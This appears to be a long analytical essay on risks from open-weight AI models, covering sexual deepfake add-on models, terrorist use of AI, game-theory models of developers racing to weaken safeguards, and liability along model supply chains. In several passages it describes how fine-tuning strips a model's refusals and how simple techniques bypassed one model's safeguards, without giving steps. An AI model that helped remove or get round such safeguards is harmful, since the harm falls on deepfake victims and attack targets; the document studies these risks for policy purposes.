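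Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The share of Flux add-on models on Civitai that depicted real people also rose steadily from August, reaching 44 percent in December. Growth in the catalogue alone would raise the count but not the share, so the rising share is stronger evidence than most tallies of altered text models, although it covers only five months on one host. Flux offered better images and cheaper fine-tuning, improvements any developer would want to make, and within weeks other people were using them to make models that depicted real people.

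Here too, a few people uploaded many of the models. One user uploaded 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one. Money seems to have played a small part, since tips on all these models totaled about $1,500.

Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and could not count the images other people made. As evidence of harm, they cite surveys in which 13 percent of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake and 15 percent of American high school students had heard of one depicting someone connected with their school. The surveys don't identify the software used, and some of the images probably came from tools other than altered open models. But Kapoor and colleagues had already documented victims of fine-tuned open models. The claim that altered open models contribute to this harm is well supported, though the size of their share is unknown.

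Images may have caused harm sooner than dangerous instructions because they take fewer further steps to hurt someone. Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate only has to share it, whereas someone with instructions for making a toxin still needs materials, skill and a way to deliver it.

### Severe harm on record, and a forecast

The best-documented cases of terrorists using AI so far involve mainstream systems. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using major frontier systems to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. None of this had yet led to a mass-casualty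 attack of the kind AI safety experts warn about.

Some analysts doubt that generative AI will fundamentally change terrorist threats soon. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) argues that many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Altered open models are already cheap and accessible, but their reliability is much less certain, and a wrong answer about handling explosives can kill the person who relies on it.

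In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a forecast called *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026). A pre-mortem assumes that a failure has happened and works back to what could have caused it. Casper and colleagues apply this to cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and look for the specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to one. They define a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, using thresholds from existing laws on frontier AI. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Casper explained their reasoning in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

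Casper writes that developers of closed models can filter dangerous research out of the training data, train the model hard against trick questions, monitor its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users. He considers the full set of safeguards strong, though imperfect, and considers it a mistake to release a capable model without it. Developers of open models have far fewer reliable safeguards. An attacker could use an open model as released, spend between hundreds and a few thousand dollars to modify it, or download a version someone else has altered.

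Altered copies also spread through distributors such as Hugging Face, where Casper counts 15,000 altered models that anyone can find with the right keywords. He describes the task of governments as making catastrophic incidents rarer and easier to endure. He also thinks that open models are often less safe than closed ones even before anyone modifies them, but Tech Against Terrorism found that the two scored about the same.

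Casper notes that no major biological or chemical incident has occurred so far, though he points to an attack in India in which those involved consulted AI models about making compounds such as ricin. He finds the evidence on cyber attacks much more convincing, because this year's best closed models have proved extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

He expects a major event eventually, and sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". Open models tend to trail closed ones by about six months, so he thinks an open model might match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Testers can easily check that forecast by running the same tasks on the open and closed models.

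He also predicts that the first major event will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This is hard to test because only an AI-enabled attack that used a well-protected closed model would count against it, and after a successful attack most people would conclude that the model had not been well protected. The prediction would be more meaningful if he specified in advance which safeguards a closed model must have to count as well protected.

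## Competition that rewards weaker safeguards

People can strip the refusals from a published model. But the developer also chooses how much work to put into safeguards before release, and competition can push it to do less.

Safeguards can drive users away, because a model that refuses dangerous requests also refuses some legitimate ones. Hugging Face's response team switched to another model for this reason after the July 2026 break-in. Safeguards also take money to build and run, and a rival may release first while a developer is still testing them. Most of the harm they prevent would fall on people other than the developer, such as a woman whose face appears in a deepfake or the customers of a hacked bank.

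### A two-developer example

Suppose two developers each earn 10 from a model, and a safeguard costs each of them 2. A developer that drops the safeguard while its rival keeps it also takes 3 from the rival, because some users prefer a model that refuses less. One developer's earnings then depend on both choices:

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the safeguard | 8 | 5 |
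| Developer drops it | 13 | 10 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer earns 5 more by dropping the safeguard. It will therefore keep the safeguard only if the expected private penalty for dropping it is more than 5. A private penalty is any loss the developer itself bears, such as a fine, damages or the loss of angry customers. If the chance of incurring the penalty is only 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed 50.

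In this example, both developers end up better off without the safeguard, with 10 each instead of 8, and the public bears the loss. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A pact between the developers to keep the safeguard wouldn't last, because neither wants it.

With an expected penalty of 4, dropping the safeguard alone yields 9, which still beats the 8 each developer gets when both keep it. But if both drop it, they get only 6 each, so they would now gain from an agreement that bound them both. Any expected penalty between 2 and 5 has this effect, while above 5 each developer keeps the safeguard without an agreement.

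Making developers pay for the harm they cause may also not be enough. Suppose the safeguard costs 2 and dropping it does 4 of damage to the public, so society should want to keep it. A developer that has to pay the full 4 still drops it, because it gains 5 by saving the 2 and taking 3 from its rival.

This assumes that users reward weaker safeguards. If they preferred safer models, so that a developer that dropped its safeguard lost 3 to its rival instead of gaining 3, both developers would keep their safeguards even with no penalty for dropping them. But users can reward a model's safety only if they are able to judge it.

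### Racing when a disaster hurts everyone

In the example, developers lose nothing when the public is harmed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines whether developers would still cut corners if a disaster hurt them too.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than lowering safety does.

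A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε of risk in the cases it would have won anyway, which make up 1/n of the total. Teams stop cutting safety where the gain equals the loss, which gives

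s = μ/(en)

with a maximum of 1. The probability of a disaster is 1 − s. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making a win risky.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e at 1 and μ at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

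| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

In the "Racing to the Precipice" model, information about rivals increases the danger because the leader learns how close the race is. When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams (how much each minds losing to another). The leader therefore takes full precautions only if its lead is large enough.

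Both results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. This exception matters little in practice. With e at 0.5, five teams are safer than two only once μ exceeds about 3.8, and by then the risk is already down to about 5 percent. The second exception is that when skill and enmity both matter little, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

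Open models resemble the case with public capabilities, because anyone can download a rival's model and test it. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology could reduce enmity, and less enmity lowers the risk in all three cases. Their theoretical model also has a single winner. Developers of open models release one version after another, and several can prosper at once, so the two-developer example fits routine releases better.

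### Whether users can keep developers safe

The race model doesn't include users. Two recent papers add them using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate their best move. Researchers then work out which strategies spread.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) studies whether press coverage could act as a regulator. In its model, developers offer either safe or unsafe products. Some users always adopt the product, some never do, some follow a free news outlet whose verdicts are no more accurate than a coin flip, and some pay for an outlet that investigates.

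In one of their settings, a developer earns 0.4 from each user who adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.1. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The investigative outlet costs 0.05 and is right 90 percent of the time, so a safe developer can expect to earn 0.36 from each reader, before the cost of safety, and an unsafe one 0.04. Users who don't read the outlet treat safe and unsafe developers alike. Safety is therefore profitable only if the share of users who read the outlet, multiplied by the 0.32 difference, exceeds 0.1, so more than 31 percent of users have to read it. If the outlet were right only 70 percent of the time, about 63 percent would have to.

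In this game, once nearly every developer is safe, users have no reason to pay for investigations and start to adopt everything. Unsafe developers then do better and multiply until investigations are worth paying for again. Average cooperation collapses if the cost of safety exceeds about 0.25 or the cost of good information exceeds about 0.35.

The outcome also depends on the starting mix of strategies. Of almost 1.2 million starting mixes, 38.6 percent ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. Small simulated populations, in which players occasionally tried a strategy at random, could escape this state.

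*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated interactions between the same user and developer, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt and some never do. A third group checks every round and stops using a product once they find it unsafe. A fourth checks every round until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, and only occasionally after that. A fifth checks only occasionally after a run of unsafe rounds instead.

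The developer earns 4 in each round in which the user adopts, and being safe reduces its payoff by 0.5. With a user who never checks, a safe developer makes 3.5 per round and an unsafe one makes 4 minus any official penalty, so safety is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds 0.5. A user who checks every round is a much stronger deterrent, because an unsafe developer then sells only once in ten rounds and averages less than 0.4 per round.

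But checking works reliably only if its cost to users is low. Bashir and colleagues ran simulations with a penalty of 0.1, far below the cost of safety. When the cost of checking was low, all the developers became safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users eventually abandoned the technology. Safe development with fully trusting users is stable only when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

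A less noticed result in the same paper applies more directly to open models. If an unsafe product still benefits its user, and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety, the stable outcome is that everyone adopts unsafe products. Someone who wants a model without refusals is in this position, because the model does what they want and the harm falls on other people.

Both games include only harm to the user, and Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out wider harm to society. Vigilant users can discipline a developer whose model leaks their data or gives them bad medical advice, but they have little reason to discipline one whose model helps criminals attack strangers. The penalty for that has to come from courts, regulators or others who act for the victims.

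Neither game distinguishes open from closed developers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) includes competition between open-source and proprietary AI in its agenda for future models.

### What people did in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a race of this kind. The researchers recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs. Each participant acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half.

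Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points, whatever the other player chose. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but then faced a chance of losing everything. That chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

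| Maximum risk to the winner | Participants analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

People in the 90 percent group chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though a player who won by always choosing Unsafe would lose everything nine times out of ten. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that this group would play more safely than the 60 percent group, and that people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60 and 90 percent groups differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation.

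The clearest other pattern they found was that players copied their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.4 times as high in a simple analysis, and 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in two fuller ones. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

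The evidence is weaker for the finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one full analysis, which was barely significant (p = 0.048), and by about a fifth in the other, which was not significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead instead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The simple analysis also showed a slight tendency in that direction. The experiment provides better evidence that people cut corners in response to a rival doing so than that people who are behind cut more corners.

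Even this finding carries over to real developers only in part. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. The risk also fell on the player, while a real developer passes much of it to outsiders and so may be even less careful. But a company also has to consider laws, its reputation and its staff, unlike a participant playing for £2. Copying seems plausible among developers of open models, because each can test which requests a rival's latest model refuses.

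### What developers have done

Zhipu is a useful case because it released two strong models within a few months. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, tested the first, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but did not refuse any of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks it received. (Dual-use work has both peaceful and harmful applications.)

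This is what one would expect from a developer under pressure to drop safeguards, but also from one that never put much effort into them or that wanted to serve security researchers. Testing the finished model can't show which explanation is right.

Zhipu was more cautious with GLM-5.3. In August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Zhipu evaluated the model with vetted security partners during those weeks and published its scores on two cyber benchmarks. CAISI found that Zhipu had not reported any cyber results of its own for GLM-5.2. Zhipu therefore disclosed more and tested more before release, the opposite of what a race to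 the bottom would produce.

The extra caution made little visible difference to the model's behaviour. The security firm Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, and refused no offensive tasks. Anthropic, a competitor, found that fairly simple techniques could bypass the model's safeguards.

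The two weeks may also have helped the security partners prepare, which refusal tests don't measure. The test results also depend on what testers ask. In the House committees' figures, Zhipu's newest open model refused nearly all harmful requests before anyone tampered with it. But a model can refuse a blunt request for malware and still carry out an attack that looks like an ordinary security exercise.

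Other developers also spend money on safety testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses a new model's effect on risks from biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It rates the effect as limited in all four areas and reports that outside evaluations, where applicable, supported this. For biology, the developer compared Beam with 12 open models and ran every automated test three times. A developer that cared only about speed would skip this work. However, a comparison with other open models becomes easier to pass as those models become more capable.

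*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Both companies have so far accepted losing some customers to this requirement, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 offers those customers an alternative. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

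### Whether openness is the cause

Developers can face pressure to weaken safeguards with or without open weights. The two-developer example also applies to two closed companies, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams can cut corners even when they know nothing about one another's capabilities. Publishing an AI system can add to the danger in that model, though, because it shows rivals how close the race is.

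Tests of existing models are consistent with this. *BioTIER* (2026) scores 52 models on how reliably they refuse high-risk biology requests. The scores run from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, to 96.4 percent for Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's own models span much of that range, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 41.1 percent and the older Claude Sonnet 4 at 28.1 percent. *BioTIER* explains that Anthropic concentrates its strongest protections in its most capable models. This is a sensible use of limited resources if the weaker models add little danger, but it also means that a closed model will not necessarily refuse these requests reliably.

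The high scores suggest that a company can refuse nearly all such requests and still compete, probably because few paying customers make them. Cyber security requests are harder to judge, since the same request may come from a criminal or from a company testing its own network, and every mistaken refusal risks losing a customer. Competition therefore probably puts more pressure on cyber safeguards than on biological ones. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern neatly, though, because it refused nothing in either field.

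Openness changes the numbers in the two-developer example. An open developer's expected penalty is likely to be lower, because investigators may never trace an attack back to a model running on a stranger's server. Many of its users, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, also pay it nothing, so they don't help cover the cost of safeguards. A closed developer has a commercial reason to keep its model on its own servers, where it can charge for access, and this also lets it monitor misuse.

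The effect on the 3 that a developer gains by dropping its safeguard is less clear. Free open models make it easier for a closed developer's customers to leave when its model refuses too much. But people who dislike an open model's refusals can easily remove them instead of switching to a rival, so an open developer may lose few users by including refusals. Refusals that are easy to remove also protect the public less, which gives the developer another reason not to invest in them.

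Users may also choose open models for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The Straits Times attributes their popularity to lower costs and the freedom to modify them. A customer who switches to save money might do so even if the cheaper model refused requests just as often. In that case, weakening safeguards would attract few of these customers, and price competition would hurt safety mainly by leaving developers less money to spend on it.

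A better test would follow the same developers over several releases. If competition is weakening safeguards, we would expect developers to weaken theirs after a close rival releases a model that refuses less, and those with the most similar rivals to weaken theirs most.

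## How information and responsibility are lost along the supply chain

Competition can favour safer models only if the people choosing between models can tell which ones are safer. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers know whether their car is sound and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell for that little, and once they withdraw, the average car on sale gets worse.

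### A market for untested models

Suppose that a thoroughly tested model is worth 10 to a buyer and costs its developer 8, while an untested one is worth 4 and costs 2. Half the models on sale are tested, but only the developers know which ones. The average model is worth 7 to a buyer, so buyers offer 7. Developers of tested models would lose 1 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers work out that only untested models remain, and the price falls to 4. Some of those buyers would have paid 9 for a tested model, and its developer would have accepted.

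The outcome depends on the initial share of tested models. Developers keep selling tested models as long as the average value is at least 8, which requires at least two thirds of all models to be tested. But even a higher share is unstable. If nine in ten models are tested, the price is 9.4, and a developer earns 1.4 on a tested model and 7.4 on an untested one. Developers then have a strong reason to skip testing, and once the tested share drops below two thirds, the remaining careful developers leave the market, even though nobody has lied about their model.

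Credible testing can bring the better product back. If an outside tester charges 1 and buyers trust the verdict, a certified model sells for 10 and earns its developer 1, which is better than leaving the market. But an untested model that passes sells for 6 more, so if the tester wrongly passes more than one in six of them, their developers gain more on average than the fee by submitting them. Even accurate testing won't persuade every developer to switch, because one who could make either kind would still earn more from an untested model (2 instead of 1). Society should prefer the certified model if each untested one does more than 1 of damage to outsiders, but buyers and sellers have no reason to take that damage into account.

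Most open models are free to download, so their price can't fall. Developers compete instead for adoption, which brings them attention, recruits and customers for paid hosting. Suppose users can't tell tested models from untested ones and adopt both equally, and adoption is worth 7 to each developer. The careful developer again loses 1 and the careless one gains 5. In Akerlof's market, the careless developer's gain would shrink to 2 as buyers lowered their offers. Here it stays at 5, because users still gain 4 from a free untested model and keep adopting it. A careful developer has to recover the cost of a certificate through extra adoption. If testing and certification cost 9, adoption must be worth 9 for the careful developer to break even and 14 for the developer to earn as much as the careless one.

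Users can try a free model before they rely on it, and they soon notice if it is slow or bad at their own tasks. Akerlof's argument applies to things users can't learn from ordinary use, such as what the training data contained or whether compression weakened the model's refusals.

It's unclear how many users look for this kind of information. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, labelled 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Documentation came up 72 times and benchmarks only 12, although some users had trouble reproducing published results. The most common subjects were getting access to a model, including licensing (137), and getting it to run (121).

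### What people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured how much developers disclose about the models that people download. Four of its authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Raw download counts are misleading, so the study counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but kept 97.6 percent of the downloads. For market shares, the study also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

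Hugging Face's records often don't show whether a developer disclosed its training data, so paid annotators labelled 2,875 of the most downloaded models by hand. These models account for 49.6 percent of downloads. Within this sample, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 and earlier to 58.5 percent in 2023, 53.5 percent in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025. The share for models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8 to 43.1 percent.

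Unlike most evidence about open models, this shows a real trend over several years, but the decline in disclosure has more than one possible cause. The largest drop came between 2022 and 2023, when image generators became popular. Until then, about three quarters of downloads were of models that classify or index text instead of writing it. Some of the decline therefore reflects people switching to kinds of models whose developers disclose less, rather than developers disclosing less about the same kind. Comparing models of one kind across the years would separate these two causes.

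The decline also differs somewhat from the one Akerlof described, because anyone can see whether a model's page describes its training data. Users chose models without that information anyway, presumably because those models were better at what they wanted. The lemons problem comes afterwards, when users of these models can't judge anything that depends on the data.

Longpre and colleagues also found a growing layer of intermediaries between developers and users. Three organisations that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. Compressed models rose from essentially none of the downloads in the hand-labelled sample to 12.2 percent in 2025. Over the same period, companies' share of downloads fell from 69 to 37 percent, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17 to 39 percent. More people now get a model from someone other than its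 original developer. A careful redistributor can avoid losing information by linking to the original page, but the download figures don't show how many do.

The figures also count downloads rather than use, so a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers counts the same as a hobbyist who never uses it. The logs cover only models that were still public when the researchers collected the data, so they omit any that Hugging Face or an uploader had deleted. The study tracked disclosure of training data but not of safety tests.

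### Missing steps in a model's history

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models from a January 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face. It included only models with a configuration file, which software needs to load the model. Of these, 52.7 percent had no stated method of derivation from an earlier model, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression, and about 60 percent had no stated licence.

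The researchers filled the gaps using traces that people leave when they adapt a model. Compressing a model, for instance, adds settings about numerical precision to its configuration file. The researchers trained a classifier on the names of such settings and the tags from each model's page. In a test on 16,579 models whose derivation method was known, it identified the method correctly 83 percent of the time.

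Ajibode and colleagues could trace 31,795 chains of derivation from an original model to a final one using only what uploaders had declared. With the gaps filled, they could trace 131,788, so about three quarters of the chains were missing from the declared records. (The paper describes the full landscape as five times larger than the visible one, but the ratio of these counts is about four.) Most of the added chains consist of fine-tuning alone, which can remove a model's refusals.

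These are estimates, since the classifier gets about one label in six wrong. They may also miss the most troubling cases. The method fills in how a model was derived when its files still name a parent, so it would not count a derivative as a gap if the uploader had deleted the parent's name. One snapshot also can't show whether records are getting worse.

Ordinary carelessness is enough to lose information along the supply chain. If each person who adapts or repackages a model passes on its developer's warning 80 percent of the time, about half of the final users receive the warning after three handovers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three further reasons why users may not learn of a risk: companies keep it confidential, they may not know they have created it, or it may arise only when their separate components run together.

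### One injury and five parties

Missing records matter most when somebody has been hurt. In an invented case, a developer publishes a base model with a warning that it often gets medicine doses wrong. A fine-tuner trains it on pharmacy questions to make it more helpful, and its answers no longer include advice to ask a pharmacist. A redistributor compresses the fine-tuned model and leaves out the warning. A host stores all three versions. A small pharmacy chain downloads the compressed version to run an assistant on its website, and a customer receives instructions to take ten times the correct dose.

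| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Whether the customer can find and sue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | The model often gets doses wrong | Improve the model or hold it back | Easy to find, though perhaps abroad; its warning helps its defence |
| Fine-tuner | What it had trained the model to answer | Test the model on doses after training | Perhaps only a username, with little money behind it |
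| Redistributor | The file and the page that came with it | Copy the warning and test the compressed version | Perhaps only a username |
| Host | Which accounts uploaded the files, and how often people downloaded them | Require derivatives to display the original warning | Easy to find, but the law often protects hosts from claims over users' uploads |
| Pharmacy | Customers would ask about doses | Test the assistant, or have a pharmacist check its answers | Easy to find, and owes its customers care |

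The base developer knew the most about the weakness and the least about how the model would be used, while the pharmacy knew the most about the use and the least about the weakness. The two parties in the middle made the changes that allowed a known weakness to cause an injury, and they are the hardest to find. It may also be unrealistic to expect a redistributor like the student who had converted more than 26,000 models to test every file.

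*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to a body that can impose consequences. The body therefore has to identify the right party. The paper argues that this is difficult in AI supply chains because typically nobody controls the whole chain, and a party may know little about others even one or two steps away.

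Cobbe and colleagues focused mainly on hosted AI services, where the provider keeps running the model and customers depend on it. With open weights, that connection ends once the user has downloaded the model.

Responsibility can be lost along such a chain even when the people in it are conscientious. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but almost always thought preventing it was someone else's job. One who worked on general-purpose methods compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another had built a translation demo from open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the parts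 because others had written them, and he expected the company that deployed the system to deal with any bias.

These views come from a small group, partly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and an engineer who disclaims responsibility in an interview may still do careful work. But the views make some sense given each person's position. Widder and Nafus trace them to modular software, which lets engineers build one part without having to think about the rest. Modularity also makes it easy to build on an open model.

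### Who has to pay

The customer's simplest claim is for negligence. She has to show that the pharmacy owed her a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused her injury. A pharmacy that lets patients use an untested assistant would have trouble defending itself.

Claims against parties further up the chain are harder to win, mostly because causation is hard to prove. To win against the fine-tuner, she would have to show that the fine-tuning produced the wrong dose, rather than the original weakness or the compression. She would need a copy of each version and a record of who changed what, and these tend to be missing. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each party can plausibly blame another.

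Under product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends this strict liability to the makers of defective components and software. The rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A base model built into a pharmacy's AI assistant could count as a component.

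But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist fine-tuner would probably be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

In practice, much of the liability falls on the deployer. It may be unable to recover its losses from anyone else, since free licences usually disclaim all warranties and, like Airbnb and DoorDash, it may have no contract with the developer. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that owning the finished system does not alone make a company responsible for layers it can't control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* instead proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and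 could have prevented. That is fairer, but a court would have to establish all four for every party in the chain, including those known only by a username.

A simpler rule that makes the deployer pay for injuries has a practical advantage, because the deployer chooses the model, knows how people will use it, and would have a reason to ask for test results. In the earlier example, suppose each untested model exposes its buyer to 3 in expected damages. An untested model is then worth only 1 to the buyer, less than it costs to make, so a certified model at 10 becomes the only one worth selling.

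This works only if buyers can tell the models apart. Without a trustworthy test, the average model in an even mix is worth 5.5, which is too little to keep the careful developers in the market. After they leave, the remaining models are worth too little as well, and the whole market closes, including the part that did no harm. Liability and reliable testing therefore depend on each other. A small pharmacy that can neither test models nor insure itself might stop using open models.

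Holding the deployer responsible also fails when the deployer is a criminal. If someone uses an altered model to break into a bank, investigators may never identify them. The bank's customers can sue the bank for poor security, which gives banks a reason to defend themselves but puts no pressure on anyone who built or altered the model. A claim against the base developer could fail because courts often treat an attacker's decision to commit a crime as breaking the chain of causation. They do so less readily when the crime was the danger that the defendant should have guarded against. A developer who publishes a model knowing that it is good at hacking is closer to that exception than one who publishes a translation model.

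*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* cites a case in which a regulator did find a company to penalise. The US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated robocalls that imitated President Biden. Lingo only carried the calls, but it was under the regulator's authority and could have checked its traffic.

*No One to Blame* (2026) goes further than most of this literature and identifies nine conditions under which accountability for AI can't be achieved, including gaps between organisations and causes that nobody can trace. This seems too strong as a claim about compensation, because a legislature can decide in advance who pays, even if nobody can trace the cause. A review of the paper by Cobbe and colleagues in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that the problem of many contributors has already led to arguments for strict liability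 and for enterprise liability, which makes a business liable for the harm its activity causes. The claim is more convincing about prevention, because if a deployer pays for a fault it could not have found, the people who could have fixed the fault learn nothing.

Courts are still working out much easier cases, such as *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, in which a known company operated the systems itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* presents that case as a test of how well existing law deals with breaches by AI models and agents. Nobody has counted how often people injured by open models obtain compensation, so the claim that accountability is declining over time is inferred from longer supply chains and thinner records. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds relatively little empirical documentation even of how the organisations in those chains are connected.

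### What inspection can recover

Defenders of open models reasonably reply that open weights allow inspection that closed services forbid. Anyone can test a downloaded model as often as they like without asking its developer, and most of the safeguard tests described so far depended on this access. In terms of the earlier example, it lowers the cost of credible testing, and a published result helps everyone who uses the same file.

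Open weights can also preserve evidence. If the pharmacy kept the exact file, an expert witness could put the customer's question to the model again years later, then to the base model and the uncompressed version, to see where the dose went wrong. With a closed service, only the provider can inspect the model, and may have changed or retired it by then. Cobbe and colleagues observe that customers of hosted services may notice a fault only through unexpected behaviour, and then struggle to work out where in the chain it arose. But a closed provider usually has logs, a legal department and a known address, while a pharmacy that runs its own copy has logs only if it decided to keep them.

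The cost of testing is harder to reduce for derivatives than for base models. One thorough test of a popular base model serves millions of people, but it doesn't cover the hundreds of thousands of versions that others have made from it. Each version needs its own test, and a version with 50 users has too few to justify the expense.

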